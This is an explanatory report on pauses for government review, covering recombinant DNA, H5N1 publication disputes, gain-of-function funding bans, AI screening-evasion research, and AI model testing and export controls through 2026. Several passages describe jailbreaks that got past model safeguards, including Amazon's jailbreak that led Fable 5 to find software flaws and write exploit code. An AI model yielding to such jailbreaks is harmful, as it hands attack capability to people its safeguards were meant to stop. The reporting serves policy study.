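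The EPA gave the company permits for small field tests on 14 November 1985, according to EPA (1985). The agency later had to consider the test again, and the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Expected Today to Again OK Altered Bacteria Test in State* reported that the EPA was about to approve it a second time. Opponents also went to court. The company did not spray its strawberries until 24 April 1987, shortly after a California judge dismissed the last legal objections, according to EBSCO's *Genetically Altered Bacteria Are Released into the Environment*.

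The company therefore waited more than 17 months after its first permits. Lindow began his own test on potatoes five days later. *Release Also Frees Scientist*, in The Scientist, called this the end of a five-year journey. Lilly had needed only four months for its first increase in volume. Lilly was asking to use a larger volume inside a closed tank, while the frost test would release living bacteria that nobody could be sure of recovering. The frost test also had a government permit that opponents could challenge.

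### Responsible restraint or a way to avoid a law?

Many scientists regard Asilomar as a model of responsible behaviour. Researchers noticed a possible danger before anyone had been hurt, paused their work, and resumed it with precautions they could relax as they learned more. *Pathogen Security*, which is about governing dangerous biological research, argues that scientists avoided restrictive legislation by acting first. Fredrickson called the beginnings of the affair "honorable" and thought scientists should respond to uncertain risks the same way again.

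Critics think the scientists' purpose was to avoid legislation. *Trust in Science* says that researchers acted because, in Berg's later words, they "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". The organisers of Asilomar limited the discussion to safety and left out whether anyone should alter genes at all. The committee that wrote the original NIH guidelines had only one member who was not a scientist. In August 1975, 48 biologists complained that a draft of the guidelines was substantially weaker than what scientists had accepted at Asilomar, and that some committee members were doing the research they were supposed to regulate.

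Fear of regulation explains how scientists behaved after 1974 better than it explains why they paused. Berg had put off his own experiment in 1971, when no bill was before Congress. The committee also published its warning in two leading scientific journals, which it probably would not have done if it had mainly wanted to avoid a public debate. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* reports that James Watson, who signed the letter, came to regret supporting the moratorium and campaigned against any law. His regret suggests he thought the pause had made regulation more likely.

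On Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, compared the meeting with the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month after it. They noted that individual scientists had organised the meeting, while states had organised the convention. Scheffler objects that historians have concentrated on academic scientists and federal policy, although companies soon accounted for at least 95 per cent of recombinant DNA use. He argues that local rules around Boston helped the industry grow by making it easier for companies to plan and raise money. By 2024, ninety communities in the area had adopted their own rules.

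## What happened when officials asked biologists to hold back pathogen research?

Biologists and their journals usually agreed to wait, but they eventually published almost everything. Between 2005 and 2012 a US advisory board reviewed six manuscripts on dangerous pathogens, and journals published all six. Two of them, on bird flu, were delayed about six months, and flu researchers also paused some experiments for about a year. Officials got much longer delays by withholding research money than by asking.

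### A board that could only advise

The scientists at Asilomar had mainly worried about accidents. In October 2001 someone mailed anthrax to members of Congress and journalists, and American officials became more concerned about what terrorists might learn from published biology.

The editors of major life science journals responded first. In 2003 they agreed that some information was too dangerous to publish, though they could not define it in advance. The next year a National Research Council committee recommended that scientists govern publication themselves, without formal regulation. It also wanted them to consider the risks early in a project, because colleagues have often heard the results by the time an author submits a paper.

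On that committee's recommendation, the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2005. The board advises officials, universities and researchers on how to carry out and communicate sensitive biological research. It has no legal authority to stop anyone from publishing, and it can advise on a manuscript only in narrowly defined circumstances, according to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017).

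Officials had few ways to stop the publication of a finished paper they thought was dangerous, so they usually had to ask the researchers or the journal to hold it back. Under a directive that President Reagan signed in 1985, the government may not restrict unclassified fundamental research that it funds unless a statute allows it to. Imperiale and Relman (2017), in *Options for Management of Potentially Dangerous Information Generated by Life Sciences Research*, point out that this leaves a choice between open publication and classification. They consider classification impractical for work that began in an open, international setting, and most agencies that fund biology do not support classified research.

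### Milk and the 1918 flu

The first dispute began before the board had reviewed any papers. Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu had modelled what might happen if terrorists put botulinum toxin, an extremely powerful poison, into the milk supply. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* had accepted their paper and given reporters advance copies when an assistant secretary at the US health department wrote to object.

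The journal could lawfully have ignored the letter, but it delayed publication, and its representatives met officials to discuss their concerns. The Academy's council decided to publish the paper as the journal had originally accepted it. It appeared after about a month, with a commentary by the Academy's president, Bruce Alberts, who suggested that the new board use the episode as a case study.

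Later in 2005 two teams submitted papers on the influenza virus that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918. While reviewing one of the papers, *Science* urged the authors to consult experts at federal health agencies. The health secretary's office then raised concerns, and the board received both papers in September.

The board recommended publishing the papers but asked the authors to say more about the benefits for public health. *Science* published its paper on 7 October with an editorial but, according to the National Academies, without the changes to the text that the board had suggested. The review had taken about a month at most.

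Donald Kennedy, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, soon objected to the board's role. He wrote that officials deserved a careful hearing but "can't order the nonpublication of a paper" just because they consider it sensitive. He argued that the government should classify any paper too dangerous to publish. He wanted the board to develop general principles and stop judging individual manuscripts.

Kennedy was right about the law, but his position would have allowed nearly every paper that worried officials to be published. If Imperiale and Relman are right that classification is impractical for open research, the government could rarely have met his condition. A request at least let authors and editors hear an objection they might not have considered.

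The board reviewed a smallpox genome paper that November and recommended publication with more context about safety and benefits. In 2011 it reviewed a paper on an anthrax vaccine and found serious scientific weaknesses. It thought the paper would probably no longer raise much concern if the authors corrected them. The journal *Vaccine* published the paper.

### The bird flu papers

The board first recommended withholding results from research on H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but often kills those it infects. In 2011 two research teams funded by the US government reported ways the virus could become able to spread through the air between mammals. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted its paper to *Nature*.

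The board received the papers in November. In December it advised the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and data that would let others repeat the experiments. It also wanted the authors to explain the purpose of the work, its possible benefits and their safety precautions. Some critics worried less about terrorists than about the research itself, which they considered unsafe.

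The journals held the papers, but the advice meant withholding details that health agencies and other flu researchers might need to watch for dangerous changes in the virus. No system existed for sharing those details only with them, and the board later urged the government to create one quickly.

Redacting a paper could also have put scientists under stricter US export rules than publishing it in full. According to the National Academies, scientists who accept limits on whom they tell may lose the rules' exemption for published research and need a licence to share their results with foreigners.

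On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day moratorium on experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. No official had ordered them to stop. They said they needed time to explain the benefits of the work and to let governments and others discuss its risks.

In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a further delay and agreed to extend the moratorium. It lasted about a year. When the researchers lifted it in January 2013, they said work should resume only in countries that had decided on the conditions for it. Scientists in the United States, and those elsewhere with American funding, still had to wait for the US government.

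The next month, the health department issued its rules, which required a department-level review before it funded certain experiments with the virus. Scientists had started the moratorium themselves, but for much of the field it ended with a government review. The original 60-day limit mattered little because governments needed longer to agree on rules.

After the authors revised their papers, the board met again in late March 2012 and reversed its position. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper. It also voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper, but only after further changes to the manuscript. The board said the revised papers did not appear to contain information that would immediately enable someone to do harm.

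*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The board's review delayed the papers by about half a year and made their text clearer, but it did not keep the central results secret.

The two teams could in principle have rejected the board's advice, but they had reason to cooperate because the same government funded their work and could refuse their next grants. The journals depended less on the government and still waited, which suggests that fear of losing money was not the only reason for the delay.

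Fouchier had paused voluntarily, but the Dutch government then required him to get an export licence before sending his revised paper to *Science* in the United States. It said that sending the paper counted as exporting sensitive technology under European Union rules. Kawaoka faced no such requirement. Fouchier objected that the rules exempted basic scientific research, but he applied, and the government granted the licence in April 2012.

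Erasmus Medical Center challenged the licence requirement in court. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem sided with the government. An appeals court set that ruling aside in July 2015, but did not decide whether scientists need a licence to publish such work. Because Fouchier had already received his licence, the court saw no remaining interest to protect. American inventors who challenged expired secrecy orders had faced a similar problem.

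The litigation left European scientists unsure of the law. A researcher with a similar paper could apply for a licence, which officials might refuse, or publish without one and risk prosecution. Fouchier got a licence quickly by complying, but because he complied, his institution lost the chance to get a clear answer about the law.

### What journals did next

The dispute made *Nature* less willing to withhold information. Its editor, Philip Campbell, told a National Academies meeting that in 2012 the journal had decided, as a general policy, not to redact key findings or send them only to selected readers. He doubted that anyone could decide who would hold the redacted data and who could see it, or stop it from leaking out of a university. Redaction would also prevent other scientists from checking the work. In 2015 and 2016 *Nature* sought technical risk assessments of six papers, but rejected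 none because of the risks.

The American Society for Microbiology told the National Academies that its nine listed journals had rejected no manuscripts solely because of concerns about misuse.

Biologists may have produced dangerous research that these figures do not include, because journals do not collect common data on papers they change or reject for security reasons, and editors may lack the training to recognise a problem. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist who has served on the biosecurity board, argued that it was unfair to expect journals to screen papers. He wanted funding agencies to identify risky projects before they began.

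Authors also have less reason to cooperate by the time they submit a paper, because they have already done the work and need to publish it to get credit. A grant reviewer can ask for a safer experiment before anyone has spent years on the original one.

### The botulinum sequence

Scientists at the California health department found what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, and existing antitoxins did not appear to work against it. After consulting federal agencies, they published the discovery in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* in 2013 but left out the genetic sequence.

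This pause was voluntary and narrower than the one in the bird flu case. Doctors learned that the toxin existed and the scientists received credit for finding it, but anyone trying to make it lacked an important piece of information. The scientists also had not set out to create something dangerous, so they did not have to defend a research programme while deciding what to publish.

Later tests showed that an available antitoxin could neutralise the toxin after all. This removed the main reason for secrecy, and the sequence became public. The California scientists could tell when the danger had passed because they knew what it was, unlike the cryptographer Cipher Deavours, who had agreed to withhold a paper without learning why.

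The delay held back other laboratories, which needed the sequence or samples to test the claim that treatments would fail.

### From requests to funding bans

In 2014 the US government began to restrict the experiments themselves. That July, after a series of safety failures at federal laboratories, officials dismissed 11 of the biosecurity board's 23 members by email. Two of them told Reuters that they had received no warning (Begley and Morgan, 2014).

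In October the White House stopped new funding for some gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and officials worried that such experiments might make these viruses more dangerous. The government also asked scientists funded by other sources to pause their work voluntarily while it reviewed the risks.

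The pause lasted more than three years. The board helped with the review and in May 2016 recommended extra scrutiny for work that might create a highly transmissible and highly virulent pathogen. In December 2017 the health department adopted a system for reviewing such projects before funding them, and the government lifted the pause.

The pause had nearly the force of an order for the many university virologists who depended on federal grants. They could not end it by persuading a journal or revising a manuscript, as the bird flu authors had done.

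**The 2025 order.** On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". A stricter review policy from 2024 was due to take effect the next day, and universities had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace that policy.

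NIH almost immediately stopped accepting applications for such research and told grant holders to check their existing projects for it. In June it said it would end support for the work in "countries of concern" and places with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest at least until a new policy was in place. The University of Maine told its researchers that the suspension covered collaborations that received no money but had other NIH support.

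The deadline for the new policy passed in early September 2025. That month Reason (2025) reported that no policy had appeared and that NIH still seemed to be funding some risky work on viruses. The White House issued the policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

Scientists with suspended projects had to wait throughout. NIH paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them related to tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so critics questioned whether the tuberculosis projects belonged in the same category as research on possible pandemic viruses.

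*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) can apply to any biological agent, whereas earlier policies covered particular lists of pathogens. It bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of making an agent more harmful in specified ways and could have serious consequences for society. It also bans funding for the creation of mirror organisms, which would be built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural life.

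If it is unclear whether a project meets the policy's definition, the scientist and a university committee must assess its risks and benefits. A new independent body then reviews the project and recommends whether the agency may fund it. It should normally answer within 90 days, or within 30 for urgent work. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules may lose current grants and become ineligible for federal life science money for up to five years.

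These rules give institutions strong reasons to comply, but they still depend on federal funding. Universities that receive federal funding must also report relevant work paid for by others. Institutions without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar checks, although under the policy, not adopting them could affect eligibility for future grants and contracts. A company that paused for this reason would be acting under a mild threat. An official working group will consider whether new laws should cover private research.

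Even some supporters of tighter rules disliked the policy. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for stronger oversight, thought its vague wording could make it either too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, said it would discourage infectious disease research in general. Both could be right, because a cautious university might abandon harmless projects while a less careful one might decide that the definition did not apply to its work.

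In late November 2026 the suspended projects were still on hold, and some scientists had waited about 17 months for a review that could not yet begin. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the projects will stay paused until the agency sets its own requirements and the review body exists. One part of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, and another gives them 180. The shorter deadline fell on 17 November, and Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes for its researchers, still described the guidance as pending.

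### Microsoft's protein study

The 2026 policy bans purely computational work only when it involves certain foreign institutions or people. Computational work can still reveal how to evade a safeguard. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, a team led by Microsoft tested the software that DNA suppliers use to check orders for dangerous sequences.

The researchers used AI tools to design altered versions of proteins of concern. Some differed enough from known threats that the screening software missed them. The team told the software's developers, who improved their products before the study was published. The improved software missed about 3 per cent of the problematic designs, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*.

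Microsoft also alerted the US government. Its team had begun the project in October 2023, two years before the paper appeared, but much of that time went into the research and the repairs, so caution accounted for only part of it. The company had followed the usual practice for software flaws, in which a researcher tells the people who can fix a problem before telling everybody else. The delay was meant to allow time for repairs and could end once they were made.

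The bird flu researchers could not do the same, because no supplier could fix the weakness they had described. A health agency might have improved its surveillance or stockpiled vaccines, but it could not have removed the danger in a few months.

Synthetic DNA suppliers' checks on customers and orders remain partly voluntary. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring recipients of federal life science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers that carry out these checks (Congressional Research Service, *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*). NIH has given its grant holders until July 2027 to comply. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should extend the system to buyers without federal funding.

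Microsoft's team published its main findings but withheld some data and methods. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit in Geneva, controls access to this material. Researchers must say who they are and how they plan to use it, and the organisation applies stricter conditions to the more hazardous parts. This arrangement answers Campbell's question about who would hold redacted data and decide who could see it, but it leaves those decisions to a private organisation rather than a government.

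## Did AI companies wait for governments before 2026?

Before 2026, AI companies delayed products for a privacy regulator, but there is no public evidence that any of them delayed a release for a government safety test. The models that governments tested in 2024 were far weaker than those of late 2026, and the American testing institute has since changed its name and renegotiated its agreements. The earlier cases are still useful for comparing how some of the same companies dealt with officials who could only make requests and officials who could punish them.

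### Police face recognition

Face recognition software compares a picture of a person with a database of faces, such as police mugshots. Civil rights groups had long warned that it made more mistakes with women and people of colour, and could lead to wrongful arrests. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies stopped supplying it to the police.

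IBM went furthest, telling members of Congress on 8 June 2020 that it would no longer offer general-purpose face recognition software (Meyer 2020, *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*). Two days later Amazon barred police from using its product, Rekognition, for one year, hoping the moratorium "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules" (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, *Amazon implements a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition*). Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until there was a national law.

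The pressure on Amazon came mainly from the public and inside the company. Its employees had asked it to stop selling Rekognition to government agencies, Courthouse News reported, and the American Civil Liberties Union had campaigned against the product for more than two years. Congress was considering a police reform bill that would have limited federal use of face recognition and banned its use with body cameras, but the bill never became law. In May 2021, about three weeks before the moratorium was to end, Amazon extended it "until further notice" (*Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*, 2021).

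Amazon's voluntary moratorium was not a pause for government review as defined here, because no state body was examining Rekognition or had agreed to. Amazon was waiting for Congress, which had not promised to act. By contrast, the biologists who paused in 1974 had asked for a government committee and an international meeting, and got both within months. When Congress did nothing, Amazon could either resume sales and face the same critics or continue a ban with no clear way to end it. It continued the ban, which became an ordinary company policy that Amazon could change at any time.

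The moratorium also had a limited effect on the police. Most departments bought face recognition from lesser-known firms that had not agreed to stop, according to The Independent. Amazon did not answer questions about whether its ban covered federal agencies. Vanian (2020) reported in *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year* that some critics called the pause a public relations stunt. The critics were right that Amazon lost some goodwill with police and probably not much else, but a company that cared only about publicity could have let the ban quietly expire a year later.

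### Promises of early access

In 2023, governments began asking to test AI models before release. That May, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and each company agreed to let British officials test its latest models early. Nobody had settled what early testing meant in practice, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025).

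British officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which would have let them examine the models more deeply. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, partly because other governments might then demand it too. Officials dropped the request when they realised they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface. They also worried that a company could watch the tests and adjust its model to pass, so the companies agreed not to keep logs. The testers did not type in classified information. They could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, since a model that gave expert help with the first could probably help with the second.

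In July 2023, the White House obtained broader promises from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed to have their own staff and outsiders test major new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. But the text of the commitments, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), did not require a company to show a model to the government before release or wait for officials to comment on it.

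The July promises also covered only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company could release a model about as good as OpenAI's GPT-4 without testing it. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which eight more companies signed in September, covered any model more powerful than its developer's previous best.

The companies had some reason to fear stricter rules if they refused. When the administration announced the commitments, it also said it was drafting an executive order and would seek legislation, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). But it had no bill, and the commitments would last only until regulations covered the same issues. The companies therefore faced much less pressure than the cryptographers of 1980, who faced a bill.

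At a summit in Britain that November, Sunak announced that AI companies would give governments early access to their models, but gave few details. By the following spring, only Google DeepMind had let the UK AI Safety Institute test its models before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not, according to a Politico report summarised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

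OpenAI and Anthropic made more specific promises in August 2024, when each signed an agreement giving the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements, but the announcement gave it no power to approve or block a release. In May 2026, its successor, CAISI, announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

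### What the testers found

The American and British institutes first used this access together on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. They gave the model biology questions, programming tasks and hacking challenges, and tried to get past its safeguards.

The US institute found that the model solved 13 of 40 public hacking challenges, one fewer than the best comparison model. It did better at software work that might speed up AI research. On tasks that involved improving another AI model, it averaged 57 per cent of the best improvement people had achieved, against 48 per cent for the best comparison model. In biology, it sometimes beat human experts when it could use specialised software.

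The most worrying result was that publicly available jailbreaks got past the safeguards in most cases, and British testers found that they could "routinely" do the same, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Both institutes noted that other companies' models had the same weakness.

OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December 2024, went through similar tests, with help from experts at the National Security Agency and other federal agencies. It had ten attempts at each of the 40 hacking challenges and solved 18 at least once, including three on cryptography that no comparison model solved. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* concluded that o1 otherwise performed about as well as existing models.

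The testers used an early version of o1 that had trouble using software tools and lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) therefore warned that a better-adjusted version might score higher. A company that gives testers an unfinished model has more time to fix problems, but the results may not apply to the model it sells.

Neither institute disclosed how many days it had, and both reports mention only a "limited period" of access. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) wrote in the report on Claude that more time and resources could have produced firmer conclusions. The time available may have shrunk afterwards. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), though the report was about testers in general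 rather than government testers.

The institutes gave both companies their initial findings before release, but published their reports four weeks after Claude launched and 13 days after o1 did. Nothing in the published reports suggests that either company moved a launch date or changed its model because of the findings. A company could have built testing time into its schedule from the start, which outsiders would not see as a delay. Apart from weak safeguards, which were common across the industry, the results gave little reason to stop. So the tests don't show whether Anthropic or OpenAI would have postponed a release if officials had found something alarming and asked them to.

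The institutes wrote that nobody should read their results as an indication of whether a model was "safe or appropriate for release". Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, told TIME that the science was not strong enough to rule out every risk. He also said that his institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that this was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". Testers who depend on a company's goodwill have a reason not to ask for a delay that the company would resent.

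Google soon showed that a company risked little by not waiting. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and gave the model to the UK institute only afterwards. That August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments, partly because Google had released the model without details of its safety testing (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The company got some bad publicity, but the British government had no legal penalty to impose.

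### Privacy regulators had the law behind them

Google had behaved differently two years earlier, when it wanted to launch Bard, its first AI chatbot, in the European Union. Under EU data protection law, a company must assess the risks before it uses personal data in ways likely to endanger people's rights. The company usually does not need a regulator's permission to launch, but a regulator can order it to stop using the data and fine it up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

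Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads supervision of Google and Meta because both have their European headquarters in Dublin. In June 2023 it said Google had only recently told it of plans to launch Bard in the EU that week and had not supplied a risk assessment. Google postponed the launch until 13 July, gave users more information and more control over their data, and agreed to report to the commission three months later. Bard had been available in the United States and Britain since March.

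Google paused under threat, and it also had a recent example of what could happen if it went ahead. At the end of March, Italy's data protection authority had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. To comply, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks, until it had added privacy information, a way for people to object and an age check.

Meta waited much longer. It planned to start training its AI models on European adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts on 26 June 2024. Users could object, but Meta would not ask for their consent. The privacy group noyb complained to regulators in 11 countries, and on 14 June Meta paused the plan at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Meta said it was disappointed and had already taken regulators' comments into account.

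The main legal question was whether Meta could rely on its "legitimate interests", a ground that lets a company use personal data without consent if people's rights do not outweigh its reasons for doing so. The Irish commission asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, for an opinion. In December 2024 the board replied that AI developers could use this ground in some circumstances.

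Meta began training on 27 May 2025, 11 months later than planned. By then, the review had led it to give people clearer notices, more time before training began and an easier objection form. Meta had also adopted measures to remove identifying details from the data and filter the models' output. The Irish commission required it to report on how well these protections worked. But Meta kept its basic plan and still did not ask for consent, which noyb had wanted most.

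Britain, which had left the EU but kept similar privacy law, was quicker. Meta had paused training on British users' posts too, and announced in September 2024 that it would resume.

In these reviews, privacy officials examined whether a company was using people's information lawfully, not whether a model could help someone make a weapon or attack a computer network. Bard's delay also applied only in the EU, so it did not stop people elsewhere from using the chatbot. Privacy officials got longer delays than the safety institutes, on questions less related to catastrophic harm, because they had binding rules to apply, which the institutes lacked. The EU's AI Act was not yet enforceable against developers of general-purpose models, though it has since given the European Commission powers over those models.

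Binding law may not be the whole explanation. The Irish commission had found specific gaps, such as Google's missing assessment, while the safety testers found little difference between the new models and those already on sale. A company also loses less by delaying in one region than by delaying everywhere. But the case of X, Elon Musk's social network, suggests the threat of enforcement mattered a great deal. X had already begun using Europeans' public posts to train its Grok models when the Irish commission took it to court in August 2024. Within days X agreed to suspend its use of the disputed data, and in September it made that commitment permanent.

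## What happened when Washington asked AI companies to hold back models in 2026?

In June 2026, officials asked Anthropic to withdraw its newest models, but the company left them on the market. Within hours the Commerce Department sent a binding order, and the public lost access to the company's best model for almost three weeks. Later that month OpenAI agreed to a similar request, and for 13 days it supplied its new model only to customers the government had approved. By August the White House had a framework for reviewing later models but kept its contents secret.

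### Mythos Preview

The dispute grew out of a decision Anthropic made on its own. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. Anthropic said it would not release the model to the public because its abilities had increased so much. Instead, it gave access to a small group, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The members would find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found the risks credible and called the extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

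*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that about 40 more American software companies joined after Anthropic consulted US security agencies. But Anthropic had already decided to withhold the model from the public, so its decision was not yet a pause for government review.

At the end of April, Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to about 120. The White House opposed the plan, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Political Wire's *White House Opposes Plan to Expand Access to Mythos* (2026). Its reasons were security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported Anthropic's reply that computing power was "not a constraint" and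 that the company was discussing new members with the government.

In the following weeks Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. Herrera and Nolan, citing the *Washington Post*, write that the company later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of having ties to China.

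The White House says it threatened Anthropic with export controls when it learned of the other firm's access, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had cut that firm off without any such threat. The *Post* also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released its next model. If these reports are right, some officials wanted to use their legal powers against Anthropic before anyone had found a fault in that model.

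### The order of 2 June

Meanwhile, the administration was arguing about a general rule. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes CAISI's agreements in early May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. This account comes from *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Trump said he did not want to "get in the way of" America's lead in AI, according to binarybreakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). The rejected draft proposed 90 days of testing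 before release. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes that testing as mandatory, but BGR's analysis does not.

Trump signed a weaker version in private on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review. Under the order, a developer could ask the government whether a model still in development was a "covered frontier model". The NSA director would decide, after consulting other officials, by using classified tests to compare the model's cyber capabilities with a threshold.

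If the model qualified, the developer could give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer and the government would also choose "trusted partners" to receive it early, mainly to help protect critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days for review back from the date when the developer plans to give the model to its trusted partners, though news reports often described them as the 30 days before public release. The public might have to wait considerably longer, because the order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model before everyone else.

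The order says its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But it leaves all of agencies' existing legal powers intact and gives developers no rights they could enforce in court. The Commerce Department could therefore still use export controls against a developer that declined to take part. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" but noted how extensive a review system it created.

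### The order to Anthropic

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Fable 5 was for the general public and used classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. When someone asked for help with hacking, for example, an older, weaker model answered instead.

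Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic says it had explicit approval. But in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, several people said officials had made clear that the release would be the first test of the new order. The agencies still had until August to write the procedure.

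Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning.

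Anthropic says the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not describe. An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours that day trying unsuccessfully to talk Anthropic into withdrawing the latest model.

A letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 p.m., while the models were still available. It required Anthropic, until further notice, to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026).

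American users also lost access, although the restriction did not cover them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately, so the company disabled both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, phoned Lutnick that night after realising that the order effectively meant taking the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

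Officials first asked Anthropic for a withdrawal that it could lawfully refuse, then replaced the request with an order the same day. Anthropic's pause was therefore a compelled hold, even though Lutnick's letter did not literally order a full shutdown. Lutnick could stop Anthropic with a letter, whereas in 1979 the government had to convince a judge before it could stop *The Progressive* from publishing its article on the hydrogen bomb.

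### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Amazon's researchers had used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, which its safeguards should have stopped it from doing. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it repeated the test on older and weaker models. Many of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic also said it had deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so someone could get past them without reaching anything dangerous. It said Amazon's method had done only this and had not exposed any of Mythos's special abilities.

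Some outside experts agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and saw the report at Anthropic's request, said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending software normally ask. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the White House to lift the restrictions, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

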